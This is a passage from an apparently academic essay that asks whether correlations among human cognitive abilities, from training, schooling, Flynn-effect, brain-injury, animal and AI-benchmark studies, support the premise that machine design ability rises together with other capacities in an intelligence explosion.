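People who improve most on the trained task also tend to improve most on reasoning tests, and some researchers cite this as evidence of far transfer. Gobet and Sala reply that such a correlation can arise without any transfer. For example, someone who slept badly before the first session and well before the second will improve on both the trained task and the reasoning test, whatever they practised in between. And if the average effect of training on reasoning is zero, training can help some people only by making others worse, and there is no good reason to expect that it does.

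These results have two possible explanations. Practice may increase working memory, but working memory may never have been what limited reasoning. The two abilities would then correlate only because something else affects both. Alternatively, practice may not increase working memory at all, and people may just learn tricks for the 2-back task, such as grouping the letters. In that case, a designer who could enlarge working memory itself might still improve reasoning. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to give several different memory tests before and after training and check whether the ability has improved or only the score on one task. Gobet and Sala recommend this, but many studies do not do it.

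### Learning to program

Studies of programming lessons come closest to raising people's design ability and measuring what else changes. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) combined 105 studies with 9,139 participants, mostly schoolchildren. The lessons lasted 25 hours on average. Compared with control groups, pupils who took them improved by 0.75 standard deviations on tests of programming and by 0.47 on tests of other skills.

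Only 13 of the studies measured programming skill, so the averages for near and far transfer come largely from different groups of pupils. Comparing them is therefore weak evidence that more than half of the gain in programming carried over to other abilities. The far-transfer effect was 0.64 when the control group received no alternative teaching and only 0.15 when it did, and about 70% of all the effects in the analysis came from comparisons with untreated groups. Better-designed studies also found less near transfer. The effect was 0.29 when researchers assigned pupils to groups at random and 0.95 when they did not. Removing a few extreme results lowered the far-transfer effect from 0.47 to 0.39, and the effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished reports and theses.

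An effect of 0.15 is small, but it is not the zero that Gobet and Sala found for cognitive training. One reason may be that programming has more in common with the other skills in these studies than the 2-back task has with an IQ test. The effects on individual skills, averaged over all types of control group, were:

| Skill | Effect of learning to program | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
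| Creative thinking | 0.73 | 0.27 to 1.20 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.80 |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.88 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 | 0.08 to 0.67 |
| Achievement in other school subjects | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Literacy | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 |

The wide intervals overlap so much that the order of the first few skills means little. Some of the gain in mathematics may not be far transfer, because the children in several studies had practised part of what the test measured. They learned Logo, a language for drawing shapes with simple commands, and then took a test on geometry.

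The result for literacy is more informative. Teaching children to program did not, on average, improve their reading and writing, even though aptitude for foreign languages correlated at 0.54 with the quality of a person's first program in Prat and colleagues' experiment with adult beginners. The comparison is imperfect, because aptitude for learning a language is not the same as reading comprehension, and few studies measured literacy. Still, we would expect this pattern if a talent for language helps people learn to program but programming does not develop that talent.

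Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer (2021), in *Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code*, caution that the evidence does not justify strict causal conclusions, because many of the studies were not randomised trials. They also think that transfer to other skills doesn't happen unless teachers train it explicitly. If the same is true of design ability, other capacities might rise with it only when somebody deliberately connects them. A child who has learned to draw a square in Logo is also far less skilled at design than an engineer whose machines design other machines.

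### Schooling

Schooling lasts much longer than any training course, and it does raise IQ scores. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) analysed data on more than 600,000 people from three kinds of study designed to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of abler pupils to stay in school longer.

Some studies compare people who had similar scores on an early test but then spent different lengths of time in education, and find that an extra year adds about 1.2 IQ points. Others examine laws that made pupils stay at school longer, and find a gain of about 2.1 points a year. The rest compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. These studies find a gain of 5.2 points, though nobody has checked whether it lasts into adulthood.

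The gains are broad. In the studies of cutoff dates, scores rose by about 5 points both on tests of fluid abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and on tests of acquired knowledge. Gains were larger on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points), but even the smaller gain is far more than brain training achieves. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, also found effects on working memory, reasoning and knowledge among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11.

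It is less clear whether schooling raises one general ability or many separate ones. Most of the studies Ritchie and Tucker-Drob analysed used individual tests, so they could not settle this. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) had already addressed the question directly in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*. They used data on 1,091 Scots who took ten varied tests at about 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11. If schooling raises g, scores on every test should improve in proportion to the test's loading on g. If it teaches separate skills, the improvements need not follow the loadings, and some scores may not improve at all.

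The researchers compared three models that all accounted for the score at age 11. In the first, schooling affected test scores only through g. In the second, it affected g and some test scores directly. In the third, it affected only scores on individual tests, and this model fitted best. Schooling was directly linked to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on a test of remembering stories. It had no direct link to scores on the other three, which all require holding a sequence in mind for a few seconds.

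All three models fitted the data well, and the differences between them were modest. The participants also took the tests more than fifty years after most of them had left school, and a general effect could have faded by then. Judd and colleagues did find an effect on working memory in children. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that g differs slightly between the three models. If schooling raises some people's scores on seven tests more than other people's, those scores will correlate partly for that reason, and in the third model this part of the correlation is explained by schooling instead of g.

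*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* criticises studies that estimate the effect of higher education by controlling for an earlier test score, and the Scottish study has a similar design. Because no test is perfectly accurate, pupils who stayed on at school were probably a little abler than others with the same score at 11, and they would have done better at 70 even if the extra schooling had taught them nothing. The study may therefore overestimate the benefits of schooling. But the hidden advantage is in general ability, so it should make schooling look as if it raised g. It does not easily explain why the model without an effect on g fitted best.

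Schools teach reading, arithmetic, history and science together, so pupils improve at many things partly because they practise many things. This makes the breadth of the gains weaker evidence for the correlation premise. Training in a single skill, such as programming, is a better model of a designer who improves only at design.

### Changes between generations

Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The rise was too fast for genetic change to explain, so it shows how different abilities respond when the conditions people grow up in change.

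In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) studied 1,187 children from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took Wechsler tests between 1957 and 1999. Overall IQ rose by 3.05 points per decade of birth, but the gains varied widely across subtests. Coding, in which children copy symbols according to a key as fast as they can, rose by 5.2 points per decade, while vocabulary showed no clear change.

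The researchers then estimated how much each subtest score should have risen if the whole gain had come through g. The gains on eight of the eleven subtests differed from these estimates in at least one of two analyses. One analysis compared children born at different times, and the other compared scores on older and newer versions of the test. The table shows the differences in the first analysis, converted to IQ points per decade.

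| Subtest | What children do | Gain compared with prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Copy symbols using a key | +3.3 |
| Picture arrangement | Put pictures in order to tell a story | +3.2 |
| Picture completion | Find what is missing from a picture | +1.2 |
| Block design | Copy patterns with blocks | +1.1 |
| Similarities | Explain how two things are alike | −1.1 |
| Information | Answer general knowledge questions | −1.9 |
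| Vocabulary | Define words | −3.3 |

The result for block design was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. More importantly, the model assumes that a single factor connects all eleven subtests, and it fitted the data poorly by some measures, so the exact figures are uncertain. But in Wechsler batteries, vocabulary usually has one of the highest loadings on g and coding one of the lowest. A rise in g alone should therefore have raised vocabulary more than coding, but coding rose more.

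Most earlier studies, though not all, have found that gains are not larger for abilities with higher loadings. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, in which the abilities that improved most tended to have lower loadings. Some psychologists call such gains "hollow" because they think people have become better at certain tests without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues reject the label because g is a statistical summary and better reasoning can be valuable even if vocabulary does not improve. They suggest that modern societies reward people for specialising, which improves some abilities more than others.

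In the Austrian air force data, two verbal abilities moved in opposite directions while the correlations between tests persisted. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that between 1992 and 2016, scores for verbal fluency rose by 0.32 IQ points a year, or nearly 8 points in total, while scores for verbal analogies fell by 0.30 a year, or about 7 points. Someone who knew only that the tests correlated positively in 1992 would have expected the two scores to move in the same direction. The estimates are rough because the sample was only 204 people.

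If environmental change can pull human abilities apart within a few decades, the correlations among today's designers are weak evidence about their successors.

### Brain injury

Brain injuries lower abilities and often affect only one part of the brain. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, used such injuries to test competing explanations of the positive manifold. Each explanation implies a different effect of losing one ability. If abilities support one another, damage to one should weaken the rest.

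Protzko and Colom conclude that damage to a small area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, impairs particular abilities rather than all of them. They think this counts against mutualism, network models and theories of overlapping processes. They think the evidence best supports one version of Thomson's bonds model and a model in which g and more specific abilities influence test scores separately. In the second model, an injury can destroy a specific ability and leave g intact.

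Supporters of mutualism can reply that an adult who loses some memory may keep the reasoning strategies that a good memory helped them learn in childhood. Even if abilities kept supporting one another throughout life, the effect might be hard to detect. With the values in van der Maas and colleagues' main simulation, reducing the limit of one ability would eventually lower each of the others by only a sixth as much as it lowered that ability.

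Damage to some small areas of the brain can also affect many abilities. *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus* examined patients with injuries to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain with connections to much of the cortex. Injuries to one part of it were associated with poor performance on several kinds of tasks. Some parts of the brain therefore serve many abilities at once. This does not contradict Protzko and Colom, whose claim is about the cortex.

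It is also hard to show that a deficit is limited to one ability. *Cognition disconnected* reports that maps of which injuries impair which abilities changed when the researchers accounted for g. A patient who does badly on a language test after a stroke may have lost something specific to language, something more general, or both. A researcher who looks at one test at a time can't tell which.

On balance, the injuries suggest that abilities which correlate across people can change separately, but that some changes affect many of them. The injuries are weaker evidence about improvement. Many abilities may need a working thalamus without improving further if the thalamus becomes better than normal, just as a car needs a working battery to start and to power its headlights but doesn't go faster with a better one.

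### Harms that lower many abilities

Some harms affect many abilities together. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which the whole brain needs to develop, so a severe shortage before birth can impair language, memory and reasoning. Lead also damages the developing brain, and children exposed to more of it tend to have lower IQs. Preventing either harm therefore benefits many abilities, including ones nobody was trying to improve.

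These examples favour the correlation premise because they show that human abilities share conditions that people can change, but they do not require a single general ability. Giangrande and colleagues mention iodine deficiency, fetal alcohol syndrome and traumatic brain injury as causes of serious deficits that do not follow g exactly, so a harm can affect many abilities but some much more than others.

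A shared condition of this kind can be important even if it contributes little to the correlations between tests. Suppose that, without iodine deficiency, two abilities would be unrelated and each would have a standard deviation of 15 points. If half the children in a region have a deficiency that lowers both abilities by 10 points, the variance of each test rises from 225 to 250, and the covariance between the tests rises from 0 to 25. The correlation is then 25/250 = 0.10, which a researcher might dismiss. Yet preventing the deficiency would raise both abilities by 10 points in half the children. In the opening example, the correlation between memory and reasoning was five times as high, but practising one did not improve the other.

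However, preventing a harm can raise abilities only so far. Once children get enough iodine, more does not make them smarter, and their exposure to lead cannot fall below zero. Loose tracking allows no such ceiling, so a designer who relied on shared conditions would need a condition that keeps improving many capacities long after every deficiency is gone. More schooling is the nearest human equivalent, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study of whether each additional year adds as much as the one before, and they suspect that the gains eventually level off.

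## Whether the human correlations should hold in animals and machines

The test batteries, career records and training experiments all come from humans. Anyone who uses them to make predictions about machines assumes that whatever makes abilities correlate in people also operates in machines. Samples from 31 countries give a better estimate of the human correlations than a sample from one, but they provide no data on other kinds of minds.

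### A small region of possible minds

Machines need not have the brain, the long childhood or the human teachers that people have in common. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that sexual reproduction keeps the design of human minds uniform. If a mental mechanism needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten. Evolution can therefore build complicated mechanisms only from genes that nearly everyone has, and people differ mainly in the details. Nothing similar limits how much the designs of machines can vary.

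Calculators and chess programs show how easily a machine can have one ability without the others that accompany it in people. Performance in school mathematics correlates strongly with g, yet a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person and does nothing else. Chess skill also correlates with test scores, though less strongly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that the best chess program can't find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in plain view of its camera can't make a legal move. They argue that IQ-test puzzles indicate other abilities at best only in humans, so a machine's high score on such a test is not evidence of broad ability.

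These cases show that a system can be good at arithmetic or chess without having other abilities. They are weaker evidence about design ability. Engineers could build a calculator because arithmetic has a few simple rules, whereas designing a capable machine seems to require several abilities, including language, mathematics and some knowledge of what the machine is for. But people also thought chess required a broad intellect until a machine without one mastered it.

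### What could play the same role in a machine

If the human correlations come from conditions that people share, machines under similar conditions might show similar correlations. Each explanation of the human pattern has a rough counterpart in machines.

In machines, the shared resource that corresponds to mental speed or working memory is compute, or processing power. Suppose a machine divides its compute between design and medicine, and its ability at each is proportional to the compute that task gets. If machines differ only in their total compute, the two abilities correlate perfectly across machines. If they have the same total and differ only in how they divide it, the correlation is −1. Nobody can reassign a person's visual cortex to algebra, so people differ more in the total than in the division. Machine designers can change either one. They can also add compute that a program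 can't use, such as by running a calculator program on a faster chip.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect breadth wherever resources are limited. Suppose an animal meets three situations equally often, with equal rewards for success, and one is much harder than the other two. An animal that can cope with the two easier situations will do better than one that uses its whole brain for the hard one. Evolution may therefore favour animals that can do many easy things. But the argument depends on equal rewards, and a company may earn more from a machine that solves one hard problem in chip design than from one that can do a thousand easy tasks.

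Overlapping mental processes correspond to components that many tasks reuse, such as a memory or a planning program. Reuse seems common in nature. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that even simple nervous systems mostly acquire new functions by using existing tissue in new ways. Improving a shared component improves everything that depends on it. But an engineer can also copy the component and tune only the copy for design, which evolution can't readily do with a piece of brain.

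Mutual growth would require training one system on many tasks, with progress on each helping with the rest. Children can hardly avoid this, since they can't grow up practising only one thing. But if a machine's makers train it only on design, its design ability and its other abilities have no chance to improve each other.

For machines, the counterpart of a shared upbringing is shared training data. Burkart and colleagues mention that chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. Machines that learn from the same broad collection of writing would likewise pick up many of the same skills, and those that learn more from it would be better at most of them. The correlation between design ability and other skills would weaken if a machine became a better designer by practising on problems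 it had set itself, because that practice would not teach it medicine or history.

Chalmers is optimistic that designers can supply such conditions on purpose. Some critics thought that machines would lack the embodiment or culture that human intelligence depends on. Chalmers answers that, if these are essential, designers can give a machine a body and the company of other intelligent systems. This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't be intelligent, but it supports the correlation premise only if designers keep supplying these conditions after they find quicker ways to improve design ability.

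### Correlations among animals of one species

Animals allow a partial test, since they are minds of other kinds, though all of them have evolved brains. Burkart and colleagues reviewed studies that gave several tasks to animals of the same species. Typical tasks for mice include finding the way through a maze, telling smells apart and learning to avoid something unpleasant. In most of the studies, a first factor explained a substantial part of the differences between individuals:

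| Animals | Number tested | Variance explained by the first factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mice | usually 20 to 100 | 30–40% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 48% |
| Bowerbirds | 11 | 44% |
| Bowerbirds | 21 | 27.5% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 34% |
| Border collies | 68 | 17% |

The figure for border collies comes from a different kind of statistical model, so it isn't directly comparable. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) has since added another bird to the list.

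Most of these percentages look similar to the human ones, but the batteries are small, which inflates the share that the first component explains. The usual mouse battery has five tasks. With five unrelated tasks, the first component would explain 20%, and by the formula for equal correlations, 30–40% corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.13 to 0.25. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures, found a similar average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), compared with about 0.30 for human tests. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, while Burkart and colleagues consider the evidence for mice robust, but they differ mainly in how they describe the numbers.

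Noisier measurement may explain part of the gap between animals and people. If each animal test had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.31 would appear as 0.185. But a first component can explain a sizeable share of the variation even when the measures are barely correlated. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports that the six correlations among four measures in pheasants ranged from −0.17 to 0.24 and averaged 0.03. The first component still explained 35% of the variation, and one measure loaded on it in the opposite direction to the others.

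In one study of 43 mice, differences in general activity, sensory ability and directly measured fear did not explain the general factor. In later work, drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more but did not improve their scores. These results are evidence against the idea that bold or well-motivated animals do better on every task without being cleverer. Working-memory training raised general performance in an experiment on 29 mice, mainly by improving their attention. Similar training has achieved less in people, but the mouse sample was very small.

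The results for chimpanzees depend on the tests and the analysis. A study of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children found no general factor in either group. Another team gave 99 chimpanzees a shortened version of the same tests and found one. Their results were stable when most of the animals took the tests again two years later. The absence of a general factor in the children suggests that the first study could have missed one in the chimpanzees too.

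The clearest exception so far is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off other fish. In *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022) caught 80 females and gave them four tasks from studies of mammals. The fish could learn that food had moved to a different plate, swim around a barrier to reach food, and compare numbers of squares. They did no better than chance on the fourth task, which involved hidden objects, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. The correlations between the other three tasks were close to zero. Any one correlation from a sample of this size could be off by more than 0.2, but three results near zero are harder to put down to chance. Aellen and colleagues conclude that a general factor is not an automatic result of how brains are built. They could compare only three abilities in one species, but one species with several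 uncorrelated abilities is enough to show that a positive manifold isn't inevitable.

Even if animals or machines show the same correlations as humans, the cause may be different. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals' scores depend more on learning associations, and people's more on working out rules. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that Burkart and colleagues treat a statistical abstraction as if it were a trait of the mind. If several mechanisms can produce positive correlations, finding such correlations in a new kind of mind is less surprising, but they are not enough to tell us which changes to that mind would preserve them.

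### Correlations between species

The correlations are much stronger when researchers compare whole species. One study that Burkart and colleagues review used published reports on 62 primate species to measure innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food. A single factor explained 65% of the variance in these five measures, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56, three times the average that Poirier and colleagues found. The factor also correlated with brain size.

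More varied samples give larger general factors, which explains some of the contrast. Great apes and lemurs differ far more than two mice do. Studies that mix individuals from several species have given less support for a general factor. One analysed the scores of 99 monkeys and apes from seven species on 17 tasks and found none. Burkart and colleagues suspect that random variation in individual scores hid a general factor, and that most of the species were too similar in general ability for one to show.

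Comparisons between species resemble an intelligence explosion more closely than comparisons within a species do, because successive generations of machines will differ in design, as species do. Natural selection has changed the design of the primate brain many times, and the species that are better at one of these abilities are generally better at the others. This is the most encouraging evidence from animals for the correlation premise.

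However, the primates in these studies share one type of brain, and much of the difference between their brains is in size. When evolution favours a particular skill, that skill can improve without others improving. Some birds that store food have an exceptional memory for places without being more intelligent in general, and cleaner fish outperform primates at problems modelled on their interactions with the fish they clean. Breeding or building machines for design ability alone applies the same kind of selection pressure.

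### How general a single mind is

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object to using g to describe any individual, human or machine. Factor analysis summarises how abilities vary across a population, and a population with a strong general factor can still include a few extreme specialists. The result also depends on which individuals are in the population. This is a particular problem for software, because anyone can change the population by copying a program.

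For example, suppose the chess and language scores of 100 machines correlate at 0.5. Adding 25 copies of one program that scores three standard deviations above the group's average in chess and three below its average in language would lower the correlation to −0.46, without changing any of the original machines.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues base their measure of an individual's generality on task difficulty. In their example, two agents attempt six tasks of four questions each. The first scores 0.75 on three tasks and 0.5 on the other three. The second scores 1 on three tasks, 0.75 on another and 0 on the last two. Both average 0.625, but the second agent is more general by their definition, even though the first agent's more even scores make it look more general. The second agent answers the easy questions and fails only on harder ones, while the first fails at every level of difficulty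 because it can't answer any question from one of the four subjects covered.

They plot the share of tasks that an agent solves, ψ(h), against difficulty, h. An agent's capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

Its generality is the reciprocal of its spread, S, which measures how far the curve departs from a single sharp drop:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²).

A simplified version of their example shows how this works. Let difficulty run from 0 to 8, and compare three agents that each solve 62.5% of the tasks overall:

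| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| 62.5% of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 3.87 | 0.26 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 3, everything harder | 5 | 5.48 | 0.18 |

If two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. So if the machines in a series of designers were all perfectly general, and each were more capable than the last, none would lose an ability its predecessor had. If capability rose without limit, the machines would eventually be able to do any task on the difficulty scale. This connection between abilities would be stronger than any human correlation, but it assumes that designers stay general as they improve.

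In practice, a system's generality may not match its capability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on tasks that involved continuing a series of letters. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series but failed on easy ones that followed a different kind of rule. In another set of tasks, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

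In 12 of 13 comparisons involving people, animals and machines, the correlation between capability and generality was between −0.32 and 0.32. The exception, a test of object recognition, had a correlation of 0.92, which may be a result of how the experiment was set up. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take these results as evidence against their restatement of Spearman's law of diminishing returns, since more capable agents were not usually less general. But the results also give little reason to expect more capable agents to be more general.

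Most of these comparisons stay within one kind of test, so an agent that counts as very general may only be good at many kinds of maze. The results also depend on the measure of difficulty. For programs that classify iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one measure and 0.11 with another. Long multiplication is hard for people but easy for a calculator, and it is not obvious how to put a problem in medicine on the same scale as a problem in machine design.

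In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed another definition of intelligence that does not refer to a population. They define it as weighted average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose. This average can rise when a machine improves at only some tasks, so a machine could become more intelligent by this definition, and a better designer, without learning any medicine.

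### Dennett's objection to human measures

Chalmers's second reply to Dennett's complaint about human-centred measures of intelligence is that the argument for an intelligence explosion may also hold with a less human-centred measure. His first reply is that a human measure still captures something people care about, just as a doctor's skill is worth having even if only humans would think of measuring it. Both replies work as defences of the argument's conclusion.

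Human-centredness is a more serious problem for g as evidence about machines. Test makers leave out questions that everyone can answer, since these don't distinguish one person from another. Human batteries therefore include few tests of abilities that nearly all healthy people have, such as following speech or picking out objects in a cluttered room. Chilson and Schwitzgebel stress how much sophisticated processing ordinary vision requires, as engineers discovered when they tried to reproduce it. An ability that hardly varies among people can't correlate with their other abilities, so human g doesn't indicate whether a machine that designs well will also have the abilities that people take for granted.

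Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further than Dennett. They think that intelligence has a huge number of dimensions, and that any formula for combining them into one score is arbitrary because an equally plausible formula would rank the same systems differently. This is a serious problem for versions of the argument that rely on an overall level of intelligence, but less serious for the version with separate capacities, which compares design ability with one target at a time, without a total score.

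They also warn that intelligence and sentience, the capacity to feel, may not go together in machines as they do in familiar animals. This matters most for happiness, which is nearly unrelated to g among people. Every person tested could feel something, but a machine that is brilliant at design might be unable to feel happy or unhappy.

### Testing Chalmers's two weaker versions

Chalmers allows that the link between design ability and a target capacity may hold only within one type of system. Human g is most useful as evidence if that type is the brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Accurate emulations of a thousand people would show the same correlations between abilities as the people do. Brain emulation is also the route to human-level AI that Chalmers relies on most.

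An explosion would require better designers than any of those thousand, though, so somebody would have to alter the emulations. Running them faster would speed up all their thinking and might leave the correlations intact, but adding new circuits for programming might weaken them. After enough alterations, the systems would no longer be the kind that psychologists have tested.

A similar trade-off applies to other types. Members of a narrower type are more likely to share whatever connects the two capacities, but less likely to be able to keep creating better members of that type. In the extreme case, one could define the type as "systems whose medical skill keeps up with their design ability". The link would then hold by definition, but it would be uncertain whether such systems could keep creating better systems of the same type.

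Staying within the type may also slow the growth of design ability. Suppose each generation within the type improves design ability by 10%, while designers who switch to other architectures gain 20% per generation. After twenty generations, design ability has grown 6.7-fold within the type and 38-fold outside it. The target capacity can still explode in the slower line, but only if someone keeps developing that line when much better designers are available elsewhere.

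Chalmers's other change replaces the target capacity with the ability to create systems that have it. Calculators and chess programs support this version, because their makers gave them skills the makers lacked. A designer can evidently build an ability into something else without having it. Human g becomes almost irrelevant, because it concerns which abilities occur together in the same person, and here the designer and the system with the target capacity can be different machines.

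The support has to come from design ability itself. If design ability means skill at creating systems with any capacity one likes, then better designers are by definition better at creating good doctors. But the chain of ever better designers needs a narrower skill, that of creating designers. A machine could be superb at this and poor at building doctors, for instance because it can test a new designer in an hour but has to wait years to find out whether a treatment works. It may not even have a test for wisdom, since psychologists do not agree on how to recognise wisdom in people. Evidence for this version would have to come from designers who have built several kinds of system, and show that those who got better at building one kind also got better at building the others.

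## Correlations between benchmark scores of AI models

Researchers can apply Spearman's method to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Hundreds of these models have attempted the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as science questions or programming problems. The analysis uses the models' benchmark scores in place of schoolboys' examination marks.

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate positively, and more strongly than people's scores on different mental tests. But these correlations come partly from comparing old models with new ones and small models with large ones, so they need careful interpretation before anyone uses them to support the correlation premise.

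### Early studies

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a far larger sample from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Near-copies are a problem there because anyone can slightly change a model and upload it under a new name. The researchers therefore removed near-duplicates, which reduced their sample from 3,862 models to 591. Two larger samples, with fewer models removed, gave very similar results.

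All 66 correlations between Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. For human tests, Ilić and Gignac give a usual average of 0.45 to 0.50, and Procopio and colleagues give 0.30. The models' average is higher than both. One reason is that the tests were alike. Nine of the twelve came from a single collection of multiple-choice exams called MMLU, and none required a model to write a program or picture a shape. Some of the tests were also very long, with up to 10,000 questions, and models don't get tired, so chance had little effect on the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

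Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has learned in training. If it reflects only achievement, models do well on many tests because developers trained them on many subjects. There would then be no reason to expect that a machine that trained its successor only on design would improve the successor's other abilities.

### Recent measurements

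Newer models and harder benchmarks give much the same result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had collected for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. A typical loading is therefore √0.75 ≈ 0.87, so two typical benchmarks correlate at about 0.75.

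The research organisation Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which depend on the order of the models and not on their exact scores, between pairs of 15 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If these abilities form a hierarchy like Carroll's, a broad ability such as coding correlates with the general factor at √(0.68/0.79) = 0.93. The broad abilities of models are apparently less distinct than those of people.

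| | Models | Tests or benchmarks | Typical correlation | Share explained by the largest factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | about 0.75 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | at least 5 per pair | 15 | 0.73 | |

Epoch AI uses these correlations to justify its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. A single scale would be of little use if the abilities of models were as weakly correlated as those of mice.

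### General capability and "Claudiness"

A single scale captures only part of the variation in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind an earlier version of the index. The first component explained about half the variance, less than the 75% above, probably because the benchmarks were more varied and included games, video and computer use. Even half may be too high, because many models lacked scores on many benchmarks. The analysis filled each gap using the five models with the most similar results elsewhere, which tends to strengthen existing correlations.

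The second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were relatively good at office work and operating a computer, and relatively bad at understanding video and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. After seeing the results, a colleague of the author said, "it's Claude", and the component became known as Claudiness.

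Epoch AI proposes two explanations for the general factor, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, developers must work on each ability separately, and abilities rise together only because developers work on many of them to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things. The two explanations predict roughly the same benchmark scores, much as Spearman's and Thomson's models predict the same correlations between mental tests.

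Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic focused on programming tasks that a model carries out largely on its own, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. Even with this spending, skills could transfer substantially between tasks, since a developer may want to improve a skill faster than transfer alone would.

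Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in some benchmarks of abstract reasoning but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, and no single score can reproduce both patterns. An extension of the index in 2026 therefore used four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long independent tasks, and older question-answering tests. At the end of August 2026, it placed the best models above every group of people in scientific knowledge but below human experts at abstract puzzles. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the exact positions are uncertain.

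Puzzle scores and science scores can thus correlate positively among people and among models, even though the better puzzle-solver knows less science when we compare a person with a model. If successive machine designers differ as much as models differ from people, correlations among today's models will not predict which of those designers' abilities rise together.

### Later models are better at everything

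A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost any task. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly just because both sets of scores rise with time, as height and vocabulary both rise with age in children. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations for this reason.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured correlations between AI models' benchmark scores. The G in the title is the general factor in AI scores, not Chalmers's G. The main analysis used five benchmarks: MMLU (the collection of exams), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programs), and GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA). For the 19 models with scores on all five, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

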